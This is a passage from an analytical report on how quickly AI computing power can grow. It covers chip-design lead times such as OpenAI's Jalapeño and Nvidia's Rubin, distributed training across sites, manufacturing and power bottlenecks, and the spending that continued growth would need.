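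The companies also use different chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's, while Google DeepMind trains on Google's TPUs. Anthropic rents both kinds and also uses Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI believes made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. A training program written for one maker's chips needs changes before it can run on another's. Engineers must rewrite the small routines that do the heaviest arithmetic, because each design moves data between memory and processor differently. They must then divide the network again to suit the new chip's memory and links, and check that the results match, since chips round numbers slightly differently and small differences can build up over a million steps.

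Even companies with long experience of several chip designs make mistakes when running a model on them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users over several weeks. Claude was already running on TPUs, Nvidia chips and Trainium chips, and one of the faults came from an error that affected only the TPUs. The error was in their compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into the chip's instructions. A developer that had never used TPUs would probably need months for a first large training run on them, although AI coding tools may shorten this.

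Mixing chip designs in one training run is also difficult because the chips work at different speeds. Trainium2 does about 1,300 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 about 1,980 trillion, so if each chip got the same amount of text, the H100s would spend about a third of their time waiting for the Trainium2 chips. Developers can reduce this waiting by building each group from one kind of chip and giving the slower groups less text.

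### Training across distant sites

Pooled chips would be spread across many sites, as even a single company's chips usually are. The biggest site Anthropic used at the end of 2025 was an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. An Amazon site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used had about 200,000 more. A million-H100e run at that time would have had to link at least three sites.

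Distance rules out some ways of splitting the work. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so chips that exchange results at every layer of the network have to stay in the same building. But the averaging between groups happens only once per step, so the delay adds little to a step of 7.7 seconds. The main constraint on averaging is the volume of data. The adjustments for 5.1 trillion connections come to about 10,000 GB, and a site needs a connection of about 11 terabits a second to send them within one step. A dedicated fibre line can carry that, but an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits a second would need over two hours per step.

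Google has trained this way for years over its own fibre. *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023) describes how the company trained its largest model in several data centres at once, averaging results across them at every step, and spent 97% of the elapsed time on useful computation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) designed a 10-gigawatt run across about two dozen American sites and judged it feasible. The sites would need fibre links beforehand. Companies can therefore combine distant data centres with little loss, but not quickly unless the links are already in place.

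Researchers have also found ways to train over much slower connections. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before averaging their results. This cut communication 500-fold and matched the quality of ordinary training, on models of up to 400 million parameters. For the million-chip run, averaging every 500 steps would reduce the required connection speed from 11 terabits a second to about 21 gigabits a second. Charles and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 10 billion parameters in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Using more groups made the models slightly worse, but this penalty shrank as the models grew.

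The start-up Prime Intellect tried a related method over the public internet. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 10 billion connections, trained on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips were computing 96% of the time when all of them were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model with 72 billion connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using the machines of volunteers who could join and leave during the run. This took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 but a two-hundredth of 10^26. INTELLECT-1's efficiency figures are encouraging, but nobody has shown that they hold with anywhere near a million chips.

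Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites. Much of its compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is the same work as serving customers. A distant site needs only a recent copy of the network and sends back the text of the attempts, so it doesn't have to take part in the averaging. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-connection model, INTELLECT-2, this way on computers around the world. At one byte per connection, a copy of the 5.1-trillion-connection network would reach a site in about seven minutes over a 100-gigabit line. Serving clusters, which are hard to use for pretraining, could start this kind of training within hours if the developer has enough useful tasks for them.

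## How long a new accelerator takes to design and what it gains

A company that has redirected and rented all the chips it can get could still gain computing power from a better chip. Designing one and installing it in large numbers usually takes about three years. Development of OpenAI's first chip, an inference accelerator named Jalapeño, has been unusually quick and is well documented.

### From idea to working chip

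*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of the work to mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring a chip team. Such a team first settles the architecture: which arithmetic the chip will do, how much memory it will have and how it will exchange data with other chips. Hiring and architecture seem to have taken OpenAI about seven months.

Engineers then write the logic design, a description of the circuit in a programming language, which software converts into a network of logic gates. Other engineers verify the design by simulating it to look for errors, because nobody can correct a circuit once it is made. Verification commonly takes over half the design time and still misses errors. In the Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey of chip projects, only 14% needed no second version. Physical layout overlaps with verification. Software places the transistors and the wires between them,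 and engineers spend several months adjusting the result until signals arrive on time and no part of the chip overheats. The design stage ends with tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory.

OpenAI taped out its Jalapeño chip in November 2025. The company says it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip (OpenAI, 2026). Designing a custom chip from scratch normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

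The nine-month figure depends on when one starts counting. About 16 months passed between the first hires and tape-out. McKay reports in *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* that by October 2025 OpenAI had worked for 18 months with Broadcom, which turned the design into a manufacturable circuit. Early in 2025, TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* relayed a report that OpenAI was in the final stages of its first chip and would tape it out in the coming months. That report is hard to reconcile with a design started from scratch in February 2025. Either OpenAI dropped an earlier design, or much of the work was done before the nine months began.

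After tape-out, the factory builds the circuit on silicon wafers layer by layer, in over a thousand steps. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association said this takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, plus about six weeks to cut up the wafers, package the chips and test them. Jalapeño took about this long. By late August 2026 OpenAI had been working with real chips for three months, so the first ones arrived about six months after tape-out.

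In the next stage, bring-up, engineers power the chip, find its faults and get software to run on it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI芯片初创公司Etched估值达210亿美元 量化交易巨头Jane Street成首个客户* (2026), getting from test chips to running AI workloads usually takes six months or more, but the start-up Etched did it in 44 days. OpenAI could write some of its software in advance, on a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5%.

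OpenAI has since sent the factory a revised version that does about 25% more work per watt, which must go through the same manufacturing steps. The company plans to install its first Jalapeño chips by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027, over three years after the first hires. OpenAI's (2025) wider plan with Broadcom, for 10 GW of custom chips, runs to the end of 2029.

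Established chipmakers aren't much faster. Nvidia named Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell chips, in June 2024, taped it out in October 2025 and began shipping systems around August 2026. That took 26 months, not counting any work before the announcement. Nvidia can launch a new product nearly every year because its teams work on several generations at once. Google also announces a new TPU about once a year. *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat, April 2026) described the latest pair as "coming soon", and the previous generation took seven months to go from announcement to general availability. Google's first TPU went from the start of design to its data centres in 15 months, according to a 2017 paper by Jouppi and colleagues, but it was a much simpler chip that only ran trained networks and used ordinary memory.

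### What a generation gains

The table compares Nvidia's last three generations by dense speed, which counts only the operations a chip actually performs. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's specification page, and its power range comes from Shan and colleagues. The other figures come from Nvidia's earlier data sheets.

| | H100 (2022) | Blackwell, in the GB200 system (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
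| Pieces of silicon doing the computing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 1 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 |
| 4-bit operations per second | no 4-bit mode | 10 × 10^15 | 35 × 10^15 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | 1,200 | 1,800–2,300 |

Blackwell's speed gain over the H100 came mostly from using more silicon. Factories can't print a single piece of silicon much larger than the H100's, so Nvidia put two pieces of about that size side by side in one package. That doubled the silicon, while 16-bit speed rose 2.5-fold, so each piece is only a quarter faster than an H100. Power consumption rose 1.7-fold. Better transistors contributed little, because both chips use versions of the same manufacturing process.

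Rubin also has two large pieces of silicon, but a newer process fits about 336 billion transistors on them, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion. Transistor count and 16-bit speed both rose 1.6-fold, but 8-bit and 4-bit speeds rose 3.5-fold, presumably because Nvidia used more of the chip for low-precision circuits. According to Wccftech's account of Nvidia's 2025 roadmap, Rubin Ultra, the next version, would double Rubin's speed by using four pieces of silicon.

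Multiplying short numbers takes less circuitry, because the size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Short numbers also take up less memory, so chips can move more of them per second. The drawback is rounding error, since a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. To keep large and small values in range, chips store a shared scale factor with each small block of numbers. Developers also have to adapt their training methods and check that the network still learns, so part of the gain comes from software. There isn't much room to shorten numbers further, since a 2-bit number has only four possible values.

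Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, has risen 2.4-fold in each generation. These accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Nvidia announced 22 TB a second for Rubin in January 2026 but now lists 19.2 TB a second.

### A fivefold gain at equal precision and power

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, Rubin has five times Blackwell's inference speed, 50 × 10^15 operations a second against 10 × 10^15. But Nvidia's specification labels the 50 as sparse, which means that it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The 10 for Blackwell is a dense figure. The gain shrinks as the comparison becomes more equal:

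- Nvidia's headline: 50 / 10 = 5
- both dense, at 4 bits: 35 / 10 = 3.5
- both dense, at 16 bits: 4 / 2.5 = 1.6
- both dense, at 16 bits, per watt: 1.6 divided by 1.5 to 1.9 = 0.8 to 1.1

A program that needs 16-bit arithmetic therefore gains nothing from Rubin in a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity. At 8 bits, which many developers now use, performance per watt roughly doubles. Comparing chips at equal power makes sense for a company like OpenAI, which Shan and colleagues describe as short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space.

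In Epoch AI's 8-bit count of H100-equivalents, one Rubin is worth nearly nine H100s, although it does only four times as much 16-bit arithmetic.

Google's reported gain shrinks in much the same way. Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud unveils eighth-generation TPUs built to support an agentic era*, reports that a full cluster of the new training chip, TPU 8t, does 121 × 10^18 operations a second, up from 42.5 × 10^18, a factor of 2.8. But the new figure is for 4-bit numbers and the old one is for 8-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, state that the 4-bit mode doubles the chip's throughput, so the gain at equal precision is a factor of 1.4. A little of that comes from having more chips in the cluster.

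Some real workloads gain more than the increase in arithmetic speed suggests, because memory and the links between chips have improved too. Using results that Nvidia and CoreWeave published in July 2026, Shan and colleagues calculate that Rubin systems do 5.4 times as much inference per megawatt as GB200 systems did at a similarly early stage. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's analysis, gives a more cautious estimate of a 1.5 to 2 times gain over GB300, the improved Blackwell system, on most programs not tuned for the new chip.

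Even the 5.4-fold gain applies only to the new machines. Replacing a tenth of the chips in an all-Blackwell fleet with Rubins 3.5 times as fast would raise the fleet's computing power by 25%. New generations therefore arrive as part of the ordinary growth in the stock of chips.

### Chips for fast inference

A new chip design could make a bigger difference to how fast one copy of a model runs. For a single user, that speed usually depends on how quickly the chip can read the network from memory. Cerebras and Groq make reading faster by keeping the network in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory on the processor itself. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. Groq links many small chips, and its newest chip can read its memory at 150 TB a second, about 19 times Blackwell's rate.

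In May 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras's machines running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 2,522 tokens a second per user. Nvidia's best Blackwell result was 1,038, and Groq's older chips reached 549. Cerebras was 2.4 times as fast as a well-tuned Nvidia system, a much smaller advantage than one would expect from the difference in memory speed.

Relying on SRAM limits how much memory a chip has. Both companies' chips can run many different models, but a 500 GB network would fill 12 Cerebras wafers or about a thousand of Groq's newest chips, which hold 0.5 GB each, whereas three Blackwells could hold it. New versions also take years. Cerebras announced its three wafer-sized chips in 2019, 2021 and 2024, and TSMC had to develop a special process to connect the parts of the wafer. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and now sells Groq racks to work alongside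 Rubin. Nvidia's own forecast is up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on very large models.

Very large gains reported for inference chips often depend on the operating speed chosen for the comparison. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the Jalapeño chip processes 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as GB300 on the model DeepSeek R1 when both serve as many users as they can. At 169 tokens a second per user, the highest speed GB300 can reach, Jalapeño's advantage is 104-fold, because GB300 can serve very few users at once at that speed, which makes it extremely inefficient. Jalapeño can reach 700 tokens a second for one user, so a single copy of the model runs at most about four times as fast as on GB300.

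Jalapeño's lead also depends on measuring performance per watt. It is rated at 700 watts and the GB300 at 1,400. At full load on DeepSeek R1, each Jalapeño processes about 13,700 tokens a second and each GB300 chip about 16,500, so a company short of chips rather than electricity would do better with the GB300. Shan and colleagues add that Rubin is a fairer comparison, because it and Jalapeño use the same generation of memory. On paper, the revised Jalapeño does about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, and Rubin does 15 to 19 trillion.

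### Chips for one architecture or one model

Designers can also save circuitry by giving up flexibility. In 2024 Etched announced a chip that could run only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It claimed that a server with eight of them would do the work of 160 H100s, a twentyfold gain per chip. Etched never brought that design to customers. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company switched to accelerators that support many kinds of network, and that its test cluster now runs some that are not transformers. A chip that takes three years to build has to run networks invented after its design began, which is a good reason to accept a smaller gain in exchange for flexibility.

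The first samples of the new chip arrived early in 2026. Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) announced the first delivery, to the trading firm Jane Street, in August. Etched's chief executive says the first rack took three years and promises that the next will take much less time. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes arithmetic circuits that run at under half the usual voltage, so the chip can sustain over 80% of its peak speed without overheating. It gives no benchmark results, so there is still no measured speed-up to compare with the old claim.

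Taalas goes much further and builds a specific trained model into the silicon. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* introduces the company's first chip, HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. The chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user, which The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* finds is eight times as fast as Cerebras running the same model. The model's answers are somewhat worse than on a GPU because Taalas stored many of its connections in only 3 bits each. Customers can fine-tune the model with small add-on sets of connections, but the chip can never run a different one.

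Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into a working chip in two months. Electronics For You's *New ASIC chip embeds AI models directly into hardware* attributes this speed to changing only two of the chip's metal layers from one model to the next. The factory can presumably prepare wafers up to those layers in advance and finish them once the model is known.

Only Taalas's design has a lead time shorter than the three months that define a capability jump. It also keeps the software fixed, since the model is built into the chip. But so far it has worked only for a small model. The figure of 12,000 tokens a second for the much larger DeepSeek R1 comes from a simulation, and Taalas planned its first chip for a leading model for the winter of 2026. The two-month lead time covers only the first working cards, and making enough of them for a large service would take longer. Developers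 now replace their best models every few months, so many of the chips would be out of date soon after they arrived. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026), which suggests that it sees hard-wired chips as an addition to flexible ones.

### How far AI shortens design

The longest-running test of AI in chip design is Google's AlphaChip. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a program that decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, mostly memory. It places one block at a time and is scored at the end on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they are. Over many attempts it learns which placements score well, and practice on earlier chips helps it with new ones. The researchers reported that the program took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that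 take human experts months.

Some Google researchers doubted this, arguing that an old method called simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help, did better. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt Google's method, partly from its published code, and found that simulated annealing and a commercial tool usually beat it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped the training too early. *Nature* investigated the paper and added an addendum but did not retract it.

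Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that the company kept using it. Google says AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of its 2024 TPU with 6.2% less wire than human layouts. That makes it hard to believe the method is useless, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative, because outsiders can't test other tools on Google's private designs. The dispute matters little for lead times, because placing blocks is only one part of layout, and doing it instantly would cut weeks or perhaps a few months from a lead time of 18 to 24 months.

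AI has since taken on more of the work. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had designed a complete, simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word description. The design was ready for layout checks but had not been manufactured. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU.

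OpenAI used its own models throughout the work on Jalapeño. The models cut the area of the chip's matrix circuits by 10% and of another group of arithmetic circuits by 8%, which is useful but small compared with the gain from a new chip generation. They helped more with speed. Using a coding agent, the team got three freely downloadable models running well on the chip in two months, though none was in the original production plan. For selected parts of one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

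Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* asks whether AI has broken the usual timelines for chip design. Shan and colleagues think the schedule shows that AI speeds up the work, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic choices and a strong team. Broadcom also helped by reusing circuits from earlier customers' chips. Nobody has published a breakdown, so AI may account for most of the time saved or only a little. Dean expects AI to shorten the whole design cycle from about 18 months to weeks. That seems plausible within a few years, because AI agents have improved quickly at programming, which resembles logic design and verification.

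Better design tools would not shorten the stages after tape-out. Wafers need 14 to 20 weeks in the factory, and packaging and testing take another six. A factory can rush a small batch, but each layer has to be finished before the next goes on top. Standard reliability tests run chips hot for 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to see how they age. Even if design took no time, the first samples would arrive after about five months and be running real work after about six. If the company then ordered the main batch, those chips would arrive almost a year after tape-out.

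The company could save about five months by ordering the main batch before it has tested any samples, but it might then have to scrap the whole batch. Even Nvidia, which has more experience than anyone, found a flaw in its Blackwell design in 2024 that made too many chips defective, and it had to change the design while customers waited.

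## What limits how fast chips can be made and switched on

Once a chip design works, the number of chips that can be made and put to use depends on factory tools, silicon wafers, memory, packaging, circuit boards, buildings and electricity. All of these were scarce in 2026. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its head, C.C. Wei, said in June that supply restrictions "are everywhere" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

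The table follows the chain in order. The times for packaging, boards and buildings are rough estimates.

| Stage | Main makers | Wait for more from existing plants | Wait for new plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | over a year | several years |
| Processor wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 14–20 weeks | 3–5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 6 months | 2–4 years |
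| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel, assembly firms | about 6 weeks, with testing | 12–18 months |
| Circuit boards and optical parts | many firms, mostly in Asia and the US | weeks, or months in a shortage | about a year |
| Data centres | cloud companies, AI developers | weeks to 3 months to install chips | 1–2 years |
| Electricity | utilities, turbine and transformer makers | depends on the site | 2–7 years |

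### Factory tools

Chipmakers print circuits onto wafers with light. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Customers wait more than a year for delivery, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 110. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), by October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

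ASML can get some of the increase without new buildings. Building and testing a machine recently took about 22 weeks, and the company wants to cut that to 15 or 16, partly by testing less and partly by using research space for production. The quickest help it can offer is probably the upgrades it sells, which let machines already in factories process more wafers.

Accounts differ on what limits toolmakers' output. KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reports that JPMorgan analysts who met ASML's finance chief concluded that the company was limited by how fast it could assemble machines, not by the supply of parts. Wei said that toolmakers blame a shortage of components. Both may be right, because Wei was talking about toolmakers in general. A factory also needs machines that deposit and etch material, from companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and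 a delay in any of them can hold up the whole production line.

At a ceremony in Arizona in early December, TSMC's CEO, Wei, told customers that the company had no more wafers to share and that its toolmakers "did not give us enough tools". TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) describes the speech as a joke about a real constraint. ASML's October forecast supports Wei's claim, though TSMC has an interest in blaming its suppliers, and its finance chief had told investors in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. TSMC's own plans also changed quickly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* describes a rise too fast for any supplier with a one-year lead time to match.

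Processor makers also compete with memory makers for the same machines. Memory companies' orders at ASML recently passed those of processor makers for the first time, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.

### Wafers

A new wafer factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, Wei said in April (quoted by SemiWiki). A company that decided in late 2026 to build one would therefore get little output from it before 2030.

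The factories that will open sooner are already under way. TSMC is adding three for its 3-nanometre manufacturing process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, volume production is due to start in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

TSMC can add some wafers faster by using its existing plants differently. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was converting tools from the older 5-nanometre process to 3-nanometre work and getting more wafers out of every factory. TSMC also raised its 2026 capital budget from the $52–56 billion it gave in January to $60–64 billion, though part of the increase covers higher tool prices rather than extra capacity.

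Nobody outside TSMC knows how large the shortage is. An analyst on the call said investors assumed demand for the most advanced wafers was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". He also said customers' combined forecasts overstate what they will need. Some of the shortage may therefore come from customers asking for more than they expect to use, which is common when supplies are tight.

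### High-bandwidth memory

An accelerator is little use without HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They process memory wafers, thin them, stack the chips and connect the layers with vertical wires, which takes about six months.

Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. When a maker switches production to HBM, each gigabyte of HBM therefore replaces about three gigabytes of memory for PCs and phones.

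SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already claimed all the memory it would make in 2026. Two months later, Micron said that it had settled prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that it could meet only half to two-thirds of some key customers' demand for memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, links the demand for HBM to memory shortages across many industries and also raises the risk of overcapacity later. Memory makers have lived through several gluts and can't predict what the market will be like when a factory they order now opens, so they have good reason to expand more cautiously than their customers would like.

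Memory prices rose steeply during the shortage. On the July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with about 68% at TSMC. He said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. So a rich buyer can probably get more memory by paying more, but is less likely to get extra processor wafers that way.

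### Packaging, boards and optical parts

In advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Wei told investors in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method from Intel because more packaging capacity elsewhere would help TSMC's wafer business grow.

Packaging should be easier to expand than wafer production because it takes far less money. Packaging, testing, mask-making (masks are the stencils for lithography) and some smaller items together get only 10% to 20% of TSMC's capital budget. The company roughly doubled capacity for its main packaging method in 2024 and again in 2025, and Focus Taiwan reports that it also sends work to outside assembly firms. But expanding one step can expose a shortage at the next. TSMC was also short of testing machines in July, because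 some newer chips need more testing.

The packaged accelerator then goes onto a circuit board with dozens of cheaper parts, including power-management chips made with decades-old processes. Wei named these as the most important older chips in short supply. The best boards also need a special glass cloth that comes mostly from one Japanese company, Nittobo.

Optical parts carry data between servers as light, and their lasers come from a few suppliers, including Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom. In March 2026 a Broadcom executive told reporters that TSMC's capacity had become a bottleneck and that lasers and circuit boards were also scarce. A missing part that costs a few dollars can delay a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. But suppliers can add production lines for most of these parts in about a year, so shortages are unlikely to limit growth for long.

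### Data centres and electricity

A large data centre usually takes one to two years to build. The quickest well-known case is Colossus 1 in Memphis, where the first 100,000 GPUs were running 122 days after work began. xAI put them in an empty factory and used mobile gas turbines until the grid could supply more power. That can work for a single site, but suitable buildings and spare turbines are scarce.

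Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than constructing it. Dominion Energy, the utility for the data-centre cluster in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that big new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at about two and a half years in 2025. A company can generate its own power with gas turbines, but GE Vernova, one of three main makers of large turbines, said at the end of 2025 that its orders and reservations stretched into 2029.

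If chips arrive before there is power for them, they pile up unused. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in. Such a stock would be a small, literal hardware overhang, because its owner could add computing power as soon as a building was ready. It probably won't grow very large, because TSMC, according to Wei, checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in storage.

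### A buyer with unlimited money

Suppose a developer has 5 million H100e at the end of 2026, wants 50 million, and doesn't care what they cost. The earlier projection puts the world's running total at 42 million, so the developer wants more AI computing power than exists. The figures below extend that projection and are all estimates.

Spending more money can hardly increase the world's supply of chips within three months. A wafer takes about five months to become a finished accelerator, so any chip that arrives within three months of an order was already in production when the buyer placed it. In that time, a buyer can get more chips only by outbidding other customers.

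About 11 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2026 will be waiting for installation. If the buyer got half of them, along with the powered buildings meant for them, its fleet would slightly more than double, to about 10.6 million. Half is a generous guess because long-term contracts already cover much of the world's capacity, although Epoch AI notes that developers may be able to buy out the current users. The buyer would have to make most of these offers to cloud companies and chip sellers. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, says the company does not play favourites when capacity is tight (Mujtaba, *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*), and TSMC has reportedly promised to keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*).

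**Within a year**, factories could switch wafers from phone and PC chips to accelerators. In the second quarter of 2026, phone chips brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue and high-performance computing 66%. High-performance computing includes accelerators, but also PC processors and the ordinary processors and network chips that AI data centres need. Assuming accelerators account for 30% of revenue, switching every phone wafer to them would raise their output by about 70%. Switching a third of the phone wafers, which seems more plausible, would raise it by about 25%.

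Output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity would have to grow by the same proportion. Memory makers could switch more wafers from PC memory to HBM, and Wei already expects PC makers to respond to the shortage by using less memory in each machine. Packaging firms could finish some new lines within the year.

The extra chips would start to arrive about six months after the switch and would then need installing, so they might add only 6 million H100e of working capacity by the end of 2027. Ordinary production would add far more, about 66 million H100e during 2027 if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The buyer needs 45 million more than it has, so it would have to buy nearly two-thirds of the world's new chips, including the extra ones. With a third of them, it would reach about 29 million, almost six times its original fleet.

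The buyer would also need data centers to run the chips. Even if all 45 million H100 equivalents were Rubin chips, they and their servers would draw roughly 16 to 20 GW, three or four times New York City's average consumption. The buyer could hardly build that much capacity in a year, so it would have to take over other companies' data centers as well as their chips.

**Within three years**, more tools and new factories would begin to raise output, but the factories would mainly be ones that TSMC had started before the buyer appeared. A rough tally of past deliveries suggests that chipmakers will have about 390 EUV machines at the end of 2026. ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 would add about 195, an increase of half. If a quarter of today's machines work on accelerators and their memory, and every new machine joined them, the number on AI work would triple. Upgrades, faster machines and better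 chip designs would raise computing power further, so a tenfold rise in the world's output of AI computing power looks possible within three years, though a tenfold rise in the number of chips does not.

By then the buyer would have passed its tenfold target anyway. A developer whose fleet grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, reaches ten times its starting size in about 20 months. Unlimited money might cut that to a year, leaving nearly everyone else who wants chips with fewer of them, but the buyer would still be far from tenfold growth after three months.

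### The cost of continued growth

Once leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total supply. Epoch AI argues that keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even though the same money keeps buying more computing power.

Spending may have to grow faster than "more than double" suggests. For the total to grow fourfold every year, the amount added each year must also grow fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 / 1.3). The table starts from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion for 2027 and uses $120 trillion for world output.

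| Year | Spending if it doubles each year | Spending if it grows 3.1-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $4 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $8 trillion (7% of world output) | $29 trillion (about a quarter) |

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that spending already takes up most of their operating profits. If it kept growing at that rate, and chips provided 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the computing power added annually would grow about 2.2-fold each year.

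Slower growth in spending would not stop progress. If spending stayed flat after a year in which the stock of computing power had tripled, it would still buy enough chips to multiply that stock by 1.9 the next year and by 1.6 the year after. Developers would also still benefit from better software.

Epoch AI allows one exception to its argument, the possibility that AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If AI systems did a large part of the world's work, their owners would have far more money to invest, and spending several trillion dollars a year on chips might be an ordinary business decision. Some AI revenue is already growing very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But that is still tiny compared with the sums in the table, and one company's revenue doesn't measure growth in the whole economy.

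Robots might also build factories and power plants faster than people do. Faster construction alone would have helped little in 2026, when TSMC was waiting for machines to put in its buildings. Automation would have to reach the toolmakers and their suppliers too, and the robots would have to be built first. Automation could well raise the growth rate in the 2030s. But a new factory would still need its tools installed and adjusted, and each wafer would still go through more than a thousand steps, so even a heavily automated industry would struggle to turn a new order into many more running chips within three months.

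## How close silicon chips are to their physical limits

Each generation of chips does more work than the last, but physics limits how far a single chip can improve. The best available estimate implies that chips built from today's kind of transistor could eventually do 130 to 310 times as much arithmetic per joule of electricity as Nvidia's Rubin chip. The true figure could easily be five times higher or lower.

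### How a transistor switches

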